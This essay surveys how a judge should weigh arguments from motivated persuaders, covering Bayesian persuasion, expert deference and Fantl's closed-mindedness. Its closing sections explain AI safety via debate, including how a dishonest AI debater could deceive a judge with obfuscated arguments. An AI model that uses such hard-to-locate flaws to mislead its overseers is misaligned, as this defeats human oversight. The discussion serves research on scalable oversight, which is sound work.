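Sixty results now point to guilt, and half of those defendants are guilty. When the judge sees such a result, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50 percent. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. (If she needed slightly more than 50 percent, the prosecutor could make the investigation slightly more accurate.) She therefore convicts 60 percent of all defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

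Discounting the evidence because of its source would not help the judge. She has already accounted for the prosecutor's motive, and 50 percent is the correct probability of guilt. But only the prosecutor has gained from the investigation. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing.

The judge would do better if she announced a stricter standard in advance. If the prosecutor knew that she would convict only at 90 percent certainty, the investigation that would win him the most convictions would implicate the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and she would decide about 97 cases correctly. The councillor is in a similar position if the consultant chooses which girders to measure but reports every measurement honestly. She can get better evidence by telling him beforehand how certain she will need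 to be.

In the original model the prosecutor cannot hide a result he dislikes, which is a strong assumption about a persuader. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a persuader who gathers evidence in private and chooses what to disclose, but cannot fabricate any of it, can sometimes do just as well. This holds if he can always run at least one experiment and the judge can respond to silence with a decision that he never prefers to those she would otherwise make. In the courtroom, acquittal is such a decision.

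Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, identify further conditions under which a persuader gains nothing by committing himself in advance. Their persuader already knows the facts and wants the same decision whatever the facts are. Ali and colleagues find a similar result in pricing, insurance and some political bargaining, although disclosure in those settings can also lead to many other outcomes, some worse for the person disclosing.

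### Knowing how the persuader chose

These calculations all assume that the judge knows how the persuader selects what to show her, which she rarely does. Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show how much this knowledge matters. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, revealing an empty room, and offers her door 3 instead. Whether she should switch depends on the host's rule, even though she sees the same empty room under each of three possible rules. If he always opens an empty room that she did not pick, she should switch. If he always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should stay with door 1. One commenter on the essay defends people who refuse to switch when nobody has told them the rule, since they can reasonably wonder why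 the host is making the offer.

A judge who doesn't know the rule can average over the possibilities, but she has to update their probabilities after seeing the argument. In the model of drafts, suppose the careless judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the persuader wrote one draft or fifty. One draft would justify 83 percent confidence and fifty would justify 50 percent, so she might settle on the midpoint, 67 percent. But fifty drafts are more likely than one to produce a sound-looking argument, so seeing such an argument should raise her probability of fifty drafts from 50 percent to 77 percent. The correct average is then 58 percent. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to hurt the judge.

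To give a statement exactly the right weight, the judge needs to know how likely the speaker was to make it in each possible state of the world. That depends on his plans. He may concede a minor point now to make a later claim more believable, so she can't properly weigh the concession without knowing about that claim. In the worst case, she would have to predict everything he will ever say before she could interpret his opening remark. No judge with limited time can do that, so she has to rely on a rough picture of how persuaders behave, and a persuader who knows this picture can plan around it.

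### Discounting the same thing twice

Even a judge who knows how the evidence was selected can apply the discount at the wrong point. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Breton proposed that a listener should lower her belief in box B as soon as the clever arguer begins, to offset the one-sided evidence she is about to hear. Her belief would then return to 50 percent if the arguer's case was about as strong as she would expect when the two boxes were equally likely to hold the diamond.

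Yudkowsky replied that the listener's belief should start at 50 percent and rise with each good point, because each one rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to offer. It should then fall sharply when he says "Therefore", because she knows he has finished. Another commenter supported this with a thought experiment in which the arguer announces that he will argue for box B, but lightning kills him before he can give a reason. The listener has learned almost nothing about the diamond, so her belief should still be about 50 percent, and a rule that had already lowered it would be wrong.

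The error grows if she marks down both her prior and his argument. In the model with ten drafts and the careless judge, a sound-looking argument has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which already allows for the persuader's search. It should raise her confidence from 50 percent to 60.5 percent. If she first cuts her prior to 25 percent because she distrusts persuaders, then applies the same ratio, she ends at 34 percent, much less confident than she was before she heard the argument. Committees can make this mistake without anyone in them reasoning badly. For example, an adviser marks down a lobbyist's report before summarising it, and the members mark down the summary because they know it came from a lobbyist.

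Lowering the prior is sometimes right for a different reason, which is that the hiring of an arguer can be evidence. If the owners of empty boxes worry more about the sale and so tend to bid more for an arguer, then hearing that B's owner has hired one is evidence against B. It is evidence for B if owners with promising boxes bid more. Either way, the listener should count the hiring once, before she weighs the argument.

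A discount for hidden evidence is also unwarranted when the reader has already seen that evidence. Yudkowsky notes that someone who is annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject and cares enough to have taken a side. She probably already knows the best arguments for her own side, so her opponent's leaving them out gives her no reason to suspect there are more. The evidence her opponent did present, such as the blue stamp on box B, still counts. She should be much more careful when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side, which is also why courts arrange for a second advocate to speak.

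### When a weak argument should lower belief

In the model of drafts, a persuader who tries hard and fails gives the judge strong evidence against his claim. The careless judge's belief falls from 50 percent to 36 percent if he writes one draft and it does not look sound to her, and to 0.3 percent if he writes ten and none of them does. The drop is larger with ten because someone with a true conclusion would almost certainly have produced at least one draft that looked sound.

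In a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a reader who receives an article in favour of a claim should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than she expected, and become less confident in the claim if it is weaker. A brilliant friend's belief in a view is some evidence for it, but if the friend defends it with mediocre arguments, Caplan thinks the reader should become less confident in it, because even someone brilliant could find no better ones. His example is a very intelligent acquaintance whose links in support of social justice had lowered Caplan's opinion of the movement.

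This inference depends on the advocate having shown his best evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) isolates that condition with a game. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above five inches ("long") or below ("short"). One contestant earns a reward if she decides "long", and the other if she decides "short". Each contestant can see all the sticks and may reveal one. If the contestant arguing for "long" reveals a six-inch stick, a judge who takes it at face value will lean slightly towards "long". But if he would always reveal the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

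The analysis covered 723 people, who first said which stick they expected each contestant to reveal and then acted as judge. About two thirds expected the strongest stick. When those people saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others expected contestants to hold back their best stick at first, and weak evidence left them at 50. Both groups responded sensibly, given what they expected.

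Outside a game, it is much harder to know what an advocate would have shown. Peter Gerdes objected in a comment on Caplan's post that people almost never make the best case they can for their views, least of all on social media, where they post largely to show which group they belong to. Supporters of a position may leave out the strongest arguments for it because they find them embarrassing. Gerdes added that even a study weaker than most can raise confidence in a claim if the reader had not expected anyone to produce a study in its favour.

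Another reader, Kevin Jackson, observed that Caplan's rule makes brilliant people the least able to persuade Caplan, and wondered whether the same link would count in favour of the movement if a fool had sent it. Jackson preferred to think less of the friend. A weak argument from a supposedly brilliant person is evidence against both the claim and the person's brilliance, and the belief that was less secure should change more. A reader who has known the friend for twenty years has good reason to doubt the claim, but one who knows him only by reputation might do better to doubt the reputation.

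A clever enough advocate can also exploit the rule of marking a claim down when the argument for it is bad. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an arguer who has secretly taken money from the owner of box B and publicly argues for box A on the grounds that it has turquoise elephants painted on it. A listener who follows the rule will then favour B, as he intended. She needs to know which side is paying him before she can learn anything from his failure. The councillor has better reason to doubt the need for a new bridge when a construction firm openly pays a consultant to spend six months making the case for one, and the worst fault he finds in the existing bridge is peeling paint.

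## The view that one should refuse to be moved, or defer

To discount a persuader's argument sensibly, a judge needs some idea of how often she falls for bad arguments. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found that he fell for almost every bad argument about ancient history. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, 2013, reposted 2019), he concludes that he should not let arguments change his mind at all in such a field.

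When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rearranges the chronology of the ancient world. It seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did, the rebuttals seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped switching sides after reading other fringe writers. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, and others invoked a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed close to proof, but they could not all be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe what professors of archaeology believe. If someone insists on giving him an argument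 against their views, he will agree that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

The name comes from psychology, where learned helplessness is the state of an animal or person that has stopped trying to escape because earlier attempts failed.

### What the contradictory theories show

Alexander justifies this view in terms of probability. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should stay at his prior.

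A reader can also use his fringe writers to estimate that ratio without knowing which theory is right. Suppose the reader finds eight of ten incompatible theories convincing. At most one of the ten is true, so false theories convinced the reader at least seven times out of nine, or 78 percent of the time. Even if true theories always convince the reader, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.3, and a theory given a 2 percent chance should rise to no more than 2.6 percent when the case for it is convincing. Ten theories are a small sample, but the test requires no knowledge of the subject. Unlike a source discount, it measures a weakness in the reader and applies equally to a sincere crank and a hired one.

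The calculation supports a weaker policy than the one Alexander describes. He writes that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, but a ratio of 1 leaves a 2 percent belief at 2 percent, not zero. It would also leave a 40 percent belief at 40 percent. A reader who refuses to be moved keeps the opinion he started with, so how well the policy works depends on how accurate that opinion was.

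Alexander restricts his own use of the policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should use it far more widely, because otherwise any politician, swindler or smooth-talking partner could argue them into anything. In his view, they protect themselves by refusing to be convinced of anything that sounds weird. He admits that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, so the rule can also protect false beliefs.

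### Fantl's case for dismissing an argument one cannot refute

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a similar policy. Alexander refuses to be moved because he can't tell who is right, whereas Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) considers people who already know the answer and then meet an argument against it. Fantl calls an argument *misleading* if its conclusion is false. An argument is *apparently flawless* to someone who has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't identify a mistake. On his account, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to lose confidence in her own view should the argument prove apparently flawless. Fantl argues that people often should not be open-minded in this sense.

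His first premise is that a person can go on knowing something after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it. Some cases of this are uncontroversial. People know that things move even if they can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing does, and they know a trick proof that 1 = 0 is wrong before they spot the division by zero. A murderer who remembers the crime still knows who did it even if the police find someone else's fingerprints on the weapon.

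Fantl extends the premise to disputed matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people have a motive to devise arguments against any disputed claim, and many of those arguments use methods that a layperson can't assess. A layperson should therefore expect apparently flawless arguments on both sides. Meeting one is weak evidence against her view, because she would expect to meet one whether or not she was right.

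The second premise is that people should act on what they know. If someone knows that a glass contains petrol, and that is a decisive reason not to drink from it, she should not drink. The philosopher Jessica Brown offers the counterexample of a surgeon who knows that the left kidney has to come out but should still check the records before operating. Fantl replies that if the surgeon knows which kidney it is, and this is relevant, she could hardly say that she must not take it into account. He thinks high stakes can make knowledge harder to get but don't stop people from using it once they have it. If the surgeon ought to check, either she doesn't yet know which kidney it is, or the risk outweighs what she knows and her reason for operating at once was never decisive.

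Third, Fantl holds that if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it. If someone says she is ignoring an argument because it is misleading, a listener may ask how she knows that, but would not normally ask why it matters. There are odd exceptions, such as a threat to kill someone unless she becomes more confident in a false conclusion.

It follows that a person who knows an argument to be misleading should disregard it, whether or not she can find the flaw. One objection is that people who are wrong will use this principle too. Someone who wrongly thinks he knows that the climate isn't warming will dismiss climate scientists. Fantl answers that any useful conditional can be misapplied in this way. If a gun is empty, it is safe to pull the trigger, and this remains true even though people sometimes misjudge whether a gun is empty. This reply defends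 the principle's truth, but it doesn't help the councillor decide about her bridge. Before she can dismiss the consultant's report, she must establish that she knows the bridge is sound, and she was reading the report to find that out. Fantl accepts that his guide is incomplete, because he says little about how people can tell when they know something.

### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's conclusion resembles one that philosophers usually treat as absurd. In 1973 Gilbert Harman published a puzzle that he credited to Saul Kripke. Suppose a woman knows that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't must then be misleading, and she can work this out in advance. It seems to follow that she may ignore all future evidence of Tom's innocence, however strong.

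Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before a witness gives Tom an alibi, the woman knows that any such testimony would be misleading. After hearing it, she may no longer know that Tom is guilty, and so may no longer know that the testimony is misleading.

Fantl accepts this, and applies it to people who know that George Washington was the first president. If enough respected historians announced on television that he was not, those people would lose their knowledge and should become less confident. Fantl thinks knowledge is much more likely to survive a counterargument that was to be expected. His view has the awkward consequence that a viewer should be unwilling, before the historians speak, to change her mind in response to them, but should change it afterwards. A reviewer of the book objected that she would then do best to switch channels before they begin, protecting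 her belief by avoiding the evidence.

A judge who works with probabilities avoids the puzzle. She may be 99 percent confident that Tom is guilty, but her confidence that a particular alibi is misleading should equal her confidence in his guilt after hearing it. If a good alibi would lower that to 60 percent, she can't claim to know in advance that such an alibi would be misleading.

### Whether amateurs have less reason to yield than experts

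Fantl's most surprising claim is that ignorance of a subject can make it easier to keep knowledge. He derives it from Bayes' theorem. Let M be the statement that an argument is misleading and AF the statement that the reader finds it apparently flawless. Then

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF)

If misleading arguments look flawless to the reader about as often as arguments in general do, then finding an argument flawless gives her little evidence about whether it is misleading.

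In an invented example, an amateur and an expert are both 98 percent sure that an argument is misleading. Each finds no flaw in 70 percent of sound arguments of that kind. The amateur also finds no flaw in 60 percent of misleading ones, compared with 2 percent for the expert. If both study the argument and find no flaw, the amateur should remain 97.7 percent sure that it is misleading, while the expert should drop to 58 percent. The amateur should barely change her mind because she would probably have missed a flaw anyway, whereas the expert would almost certainly have found it.

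This works only if the amateur's own belief rests on something that she is better at judging than the argument against it. Otherwise her incompetence would count equally against both sides. Fantl considers several other grounds for treating the two sides differently. One is the arguer's bias, as when a tobacco company pays for research on smoking. He is inclined to think that bias sometimes justifies giving an argument less weight even when the reader has the whole argument, but he has no decisive case for this and does not rely on it. Another is the record of similar arguments. Past arguments for racist conclusions looked good but turned out to be flawed, so perhaps readers may dismiss new ones. Fantl would like some version of this to work, but he points out that opponents of abortion reason the same way when they compare arguments for abortion to old arguments for slavery. He adds that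 this reasoning could also justify distrusting science, since many past scientific arguments turned out to be wrong.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that a person can read an article by industry-funded scientists, find no flaw in it and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks she can dismiss the article because she knows what the medical profession has concluded and who paid the authors, whereas Fantl thinks that the sheer obviousness of a claim can sometimes be enough, even for an amateur. Ballantyne objects that a sense of what is obvious is reliable only if it has been trained on a fair sample of the evidence, and an amateur's usually hasn't been. Fantl replies that nobody has to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople have strong support of other kinds for many beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun.

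Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who reasons that if she were an expert and found this argument flawless, she would have to change her mind at least a little. She wonders why she should keep her confidence just because she never did the work. Fantl suggests that she could equally reason that the argument was bound to look good to someone who doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He concedes that if she learns that experts have looked for a mistake and found none, she may lose her knowledge.

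That concession matters because the amateur's confidence in the calculation above comes almost entirely from her 98 percent prior, and on subjects like smoking or vaccines, most people's priors come from experts, directly or through teachers and newspapers. An amateur who is unmoved by a clever argument on such a subject is usually relying on experts, even if the conclusion now feels obvious to her. If she doesn't know what the experts think, it is hard to see what justifies a prior of 98 percent.

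### How a feeling of clarity ends an inquiry

Alexander barely wanted to look for rebuttals to Velikovsky, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests in *The seductions of clarity* why a persuasive theory might have that effect. People can't investigate everything, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough about a question. Nguyen proposes that they often use the feeling of understanding: they keep going while they are confused and move on once the matter seems clear. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get an audience to stop before it finds the flaws.

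Real understanding makes it easier to sort new cases, connect facts and explain things to others, so a manipulator will try to make his audience feel that it can do these things. He has an advantage over honest writers because he doesn't need to fit his system to the facts. A conspiracy theory, for example, can immediately explain almost any event, and believers often describe their relief at finding the world manageable. The best-designed theories also predict that journalists and scientists will attack them. When the attack comes, believers take it as confirmation, and they feel even more clarity because they can explain it away so easily.

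Nguyen presents his central claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The evidence he cites is mostly about a simpler finding, that people are more willing to believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible typeface. He suggests that people defend themselves by becoming suspicious of ideas that are too pleasing, much as they have learned to be wary of food engineered to be delicious. But some true ideas are also clear, so a reader who distrusts clarity will spend more time on them than necessary.

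In the Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an experience like Alexander's, but with arguments about advanced AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and she found its case compelling. Then she read writers who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and found them compelling too. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its rival, but she struggled to take both views seriously at the same time. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that each camp was offering a worldview, whose assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another so well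 that an outsider may not notice a faulty part. She recommends taking each worldview apart and examining the pieces.

The two camps contradict each other, so at least one had impressed her with an argument for something false. This gives her reason to put less trust in feeling convinced on this subject. It gives her no reason to put the chance of disaster halfway between the two camps' estimates, and both could be wrong. Alexander's solution of deferring to experts is also harder to use here. He could defer to an established profession that largely agreed about the Bronze Age, whereas well-qualified AI researchers disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity.

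### Choosing whom to believe

Where a profession has studied the question, deference gives the reader something to believe instead of leaving her with the prior she already had. Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares three ways of handling a public controversy that specialists have studied: adopting the view most of the experts hold, suspending judgement, or collecting the arguments and evaluating them oneself. Huemer argues that the last, which teachers usually recommend, is normally the least reliable, because experts know more and have spent far longer on the question.

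Suppose, for example, that most experts are right about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions in some field, that a careful amateur is right about 70 percent, and that her errors are independent of theirs. She and the experts will disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the experts will be right in about four out of five of those. So an amateur who overrules the experts whenever she finds the opposing arguments more convincing will usually be wrong.

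Someone who defers to experts still has to identify them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two self-described experts who contradict each other. The novice can watch how well each answers the other's arguments, even without following the arguments themselves. She can also ask how many other specialists agree with each, what credentials they have, whether they have interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A quick and confident reply may show only that someone is good at debating, and a hundred supporters add little if they would have repeated whatever their leader said. Goldman is most hopeful about track records, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anybody can check later, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse.

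Nguyen (2022) is less hopeful in *Hostile Epistemology*, because non-experts have to rely on rough signs of expertise, such as a medical degree or a post at a well-known university, and people can fake these signs well enough to fool them. A new rule of thumb protects non-experts from one kind of deception but exposes them to another. For example, Nguyen buys spirits with plain labels, on the theory that small distillers who care about the drink neglect design, but suspects that marketing companies have already started making their labels plain.

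An optimized persuader who knows that the public defers will similarly target the authorities, by funding research or founding institutes with respectable names. Deference then changes whom he has to persuade, but it doesn't remove his influence. In the example above, suppose a captured authority is right only 40 percent of the time. The amateur, who is right 70 percent of the time on her own, gains from deferring only if she picks a genuine authority more than 60 percent of the time.

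Medicine has tried to make this choice easier. Alexander recalls someone who complained that doctors ignore exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. He thinks the doctors' caution is a reasonable response to these errors. They wait for replications and literature reviews, and they rely on organisations that sift the results for them. A doctor who does this will sometimes adopt a good treatment years late but will avoid many bad ones.

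### When the consensus is wrong or the believer belongs to a cult

In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented on Slate Star Codex that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about nearly everything else. Another commenter added that states with many Catholics were less likely to pass sterilisation laws.

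A citizen of the time who deferred to judges and scientists would have accepted sterilisation, and so might one who weighed the arguments. Someone who refused to be moved from a traditional belief that the state must not do such things would have been right. Butler gave no reasons for his dissent, so nobody can tell whether he saw a flaw in the arguments, was following his religion or was lucky. The same stubbornness has kept people attached to cruel traditions, so the case is weak evidence for refusal as a general policy. It does show that refusing to be moved and deferring can give opposite answers, so a person who adopts both needs to decide which comes first.

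Refusing to be moved and deferring to authorities usually lead a cult member to the same wrong conclusion. *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness* (Fritz 2020) describes Prudence, who grew up in a cult that defers to a religious text and has a story discrediting every source that contradicts it. The text says that the Earth is flat. If someone hands Prudence an astronomy textbook, she can consider it seriously, reason from everything she already believes, and conclude that the textbook is wrong. She would think she already follows Alexander's advice, because she defers to the authorities she knows and is unmoved by clever outsiders, having learned that they deceive people.

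Fantl can say that Prudence does not know that the Earth is flat, since it isn't, so his principle does not permit her to ignore the textbook. But to her, her situation looks just like that of someone who does know. Two of the tests already described might still help her, because neither requires her to judge a difficult argument. She could look at other closed groups with sacred texts and ask how many have an equally satisfying story about why outsiders are wrong. Or she could compare her elders' forecast of the next eclipse with the astronomers'. Nguyen points out that only some fields have checks of the second kind. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, the bridges fall down, but no comparable event exposes a mistaken moral theory.

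### Declining to believe, to act and to listen

Much of the dispute is easier to settle when a reader decides separately whether to change her belief, whether to act, and whether to keep listening.

People often decline to act on arguments they can't refute. Alexander has never heard a coherent answer to the simulation argument, that we may well be living inside a computer simulation, or to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth one's wallet. He has also never met anyone who lives by these arguments. Declining to act makes most sense when the argument is the only reason to act and acting would require a large sacrifice or be irreversible.

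The opposite combination can also be sensible. Suppose the councillor thought the bridge had a 2 percent chance of collapsing before she read the consultant's report, and she refuses to change that estimate after reading it. If a collapse would cost £50 million, the expected loss is still £1 million by her own estimate. A £20,000 inspection is well worth buying if it has a good chance of catching the problem in time. By Fantl's principle, she could skip the inspection if she *knew* the bridge was sound, but a 2 percent chance of collapse is a good reason to doubt that she knows this.

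Listening to an argument is different from being willing to accept it. Ballantyne suggests that being open-minded might just mean being willing to keep thinking. Fantl objects that someone could devote a career to Zeno's arguments without ever being willing to doubt that things move, and that nobody would call this person open-minded towards those arguments. Whichever of them is right about the word, the example shows that a person can study an argument closely without coming to believe its conclusion.

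Fantl nevertheless thinks people should sometimes refuse to engage at all. If they admit that nothing could change their minds, the other side will usually stop listening, and if they hide it, they are being deceptive. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She imagines a good friend who loses a job, spends months at home online and begins to repeat the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory. One can ask how the friend came to believe these things, and hope to change the friend's mind, without pretending the theory might be true. She thinks keeping quiet about some of one's opinions in such a conversation need not be deceptive. Listening to a friend is also safer than listening to a skilled persuader, who can use each exchange to try another version of his argument.

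If everyone in a community refused to listen, no one could correct a mistake they all shared. Alexander admits that people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to end up as Velikovskians, homeopaths or even terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. Fantl's reasoning suggests that experts should do most of the listening, because they are less easily fooled in their own fields, and an argument they can't fault tells them much more than it would tell an amateur. They can also pursue a strange argument at length before anyone has to act on it, and publish what they find. Alexander, for example, could read rebuttals of Velikovsky only because some specialists had been willing to read Velikovsky.

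## The view that opposing persuaders can check each other

Some lawyers, economists and AI researchers would have the judge hear two persuaders with opposed interests, so that each gains by exposing what the other has hidden or got wrong. They would rather change how arguments are produced than rely on the judge to discount an argument, defer to an authority or refuse to be moved once she has heard it. If the persuaders check each other well enough, she no longer has to guess how each chose his evidence.

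Hearing both sides is not enough to tell which is right, since Velikovsky and his critics each convinced Scott Alexander in turn. Supporters of this view therefore need to explain why the side that is right would have an advantage.

### Competing advocates

According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, a long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition brings out more information, and this belief has motivated protections for free speech and adversarial courts. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when the belief is correct, assuming that the parties can hide facts but cannot fake them. A judge who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, since she can infer that whatever a party withholds is unfavorable to it. If she lacks that knowledge or doesn't think strategically, competition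 is not generally enough, but it can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the facts are, some party must want them known.

Suppose the councillor hears from a construction firm and from a society that wants to keep the old bridge, and both have the complete inspection records. The firm will show her proof if the girders are failing, and the society will if they are sound. She doesn't need to work out either party's motives. But two opponents can share an interest in hiding something. Suppose the records also show that hardly anyone uses the bridge, so the council would do best to pull it down and build nothing. The firm would then lose its contract and the society its bridge, so neither will mention the traffic figures.

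Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will gather them when pay can depend on the final decision but not directly on the evidence. For example, the council could widen the bridge, close it or leave it alone. Evidence that traffic will grow favours widening it, and evidence that traffic will move to a new motorway favours closing it. If the council gets both kinds of evidence, or neither, it leaves the bridge alone.

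A single investigator would be hard to motivate. If the council pays him only when it changes something, he will stop after his first discovery, because a second could cancel out the first. If it pays him for leaving the bridge alone, he can earn his fee by finding nothing. If the council instead hires two advocates and pays each one when it takes his side, both have a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also considers paying for the information itself, finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

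In both models, the judge understands any piece of evidence once she has it. That assumption is reasonable for traffic figures but poor for a long technical argument from an AI system that knows far more than she does.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems receive the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering up for the other. Developers would have a model play against itself many times and reward the winner. Afterwards they could use the trained model's answers without holding a debate each time.

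The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training to win should produce it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They also admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. The safeguard is an opponent that is rewarded for pointing out what is wrong with an answer, and ordinary RLHF has no such opponent.

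The rules differ from those of a court in two ways. Nobody has to defend the false side, because both debaters choose their own answers and may agree. And a debater can win by showing that one of the opponent's points is wrong, without answering the others, which keeps debates short. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice may say Alaska and Bob may say Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Strong debaters will have gone straight to the point that matters most, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches and temperatures.

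Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it does not trust, and the questions are designed so that a false claim will probably fail. Write H(q, x) for the judge's verdict on question q after seeing a statement x. A judge with one adviser can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

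This covers puzzles such as sudoku, which may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. With two debaters, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Alice now wins only if her statement survives Bob's best reply. With more rounds, the judge can settle harder questions, up to those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. A novice can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two experts finish the game.

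This mathematical result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues offer it as a reason for hope and do not expect real systems to meet those conditions.

### Narrowing a long claim to one step

In one of their examples, Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. Checking this directly would mean testing about a thousand numbers.

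The rules instead require Alice to state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half, so at least one of hers must be false. She says 97 and 76, and Bob challenges the 76. She then has to split the upper half, and she says 38 and 38. The true figures are 38 and 37, and Bob challenges the second 38. After ten splits a single number is left, perhaps 1,001, and Alice must claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and declares Bob the winner.

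The judge has done ten additions and one division. Doubling the range would add only one more round, so a false count of the primes below a trillion would take about forty rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies more generally how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to read, and finds that a very small part can be enough even for complex problems.

Ordinary technical disputes can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI reviewer checking a large change that an AI author has made to a program. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, where the program relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that it describes a different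 version from the one in use. A person can now settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Some disputes will not narrow this neatly. If the judge already believes Alice's false statement, Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The judge may also change sides with each new statement, as Alexander did with Velikovsky. Irving and colleagues say debate is not working if this still happens at the end, but researchers can at least detect it by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

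The prime-counting debate also depends on Bob knowing which half contains the false count. He could work that out for numbers below 1,024. For much larger ranges, he might know that Alice's total is wrong without being able to find the error.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

This difficulty arose when people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

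Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he can't tell which step is wrong. Alice can't either, so questioning her won't reveal it. If the judge has time to check five steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the wrong one is 5 percent.

Now suppose Alice is honest and all 100 steps are sound, but Bob dishonestly insists that one of them must be wrong and says he can't tell which. The judge again checks five steps and finds no flaw. This result is certain if the argument is sound and 95 percent likely if it has one flaw, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, and the judge has learned almost nothing about which debater is lying.

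Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always say which could also find the factors, and nobody has published them. Barnes and Christiano doubt this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that the quick test has a much simpler proof. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

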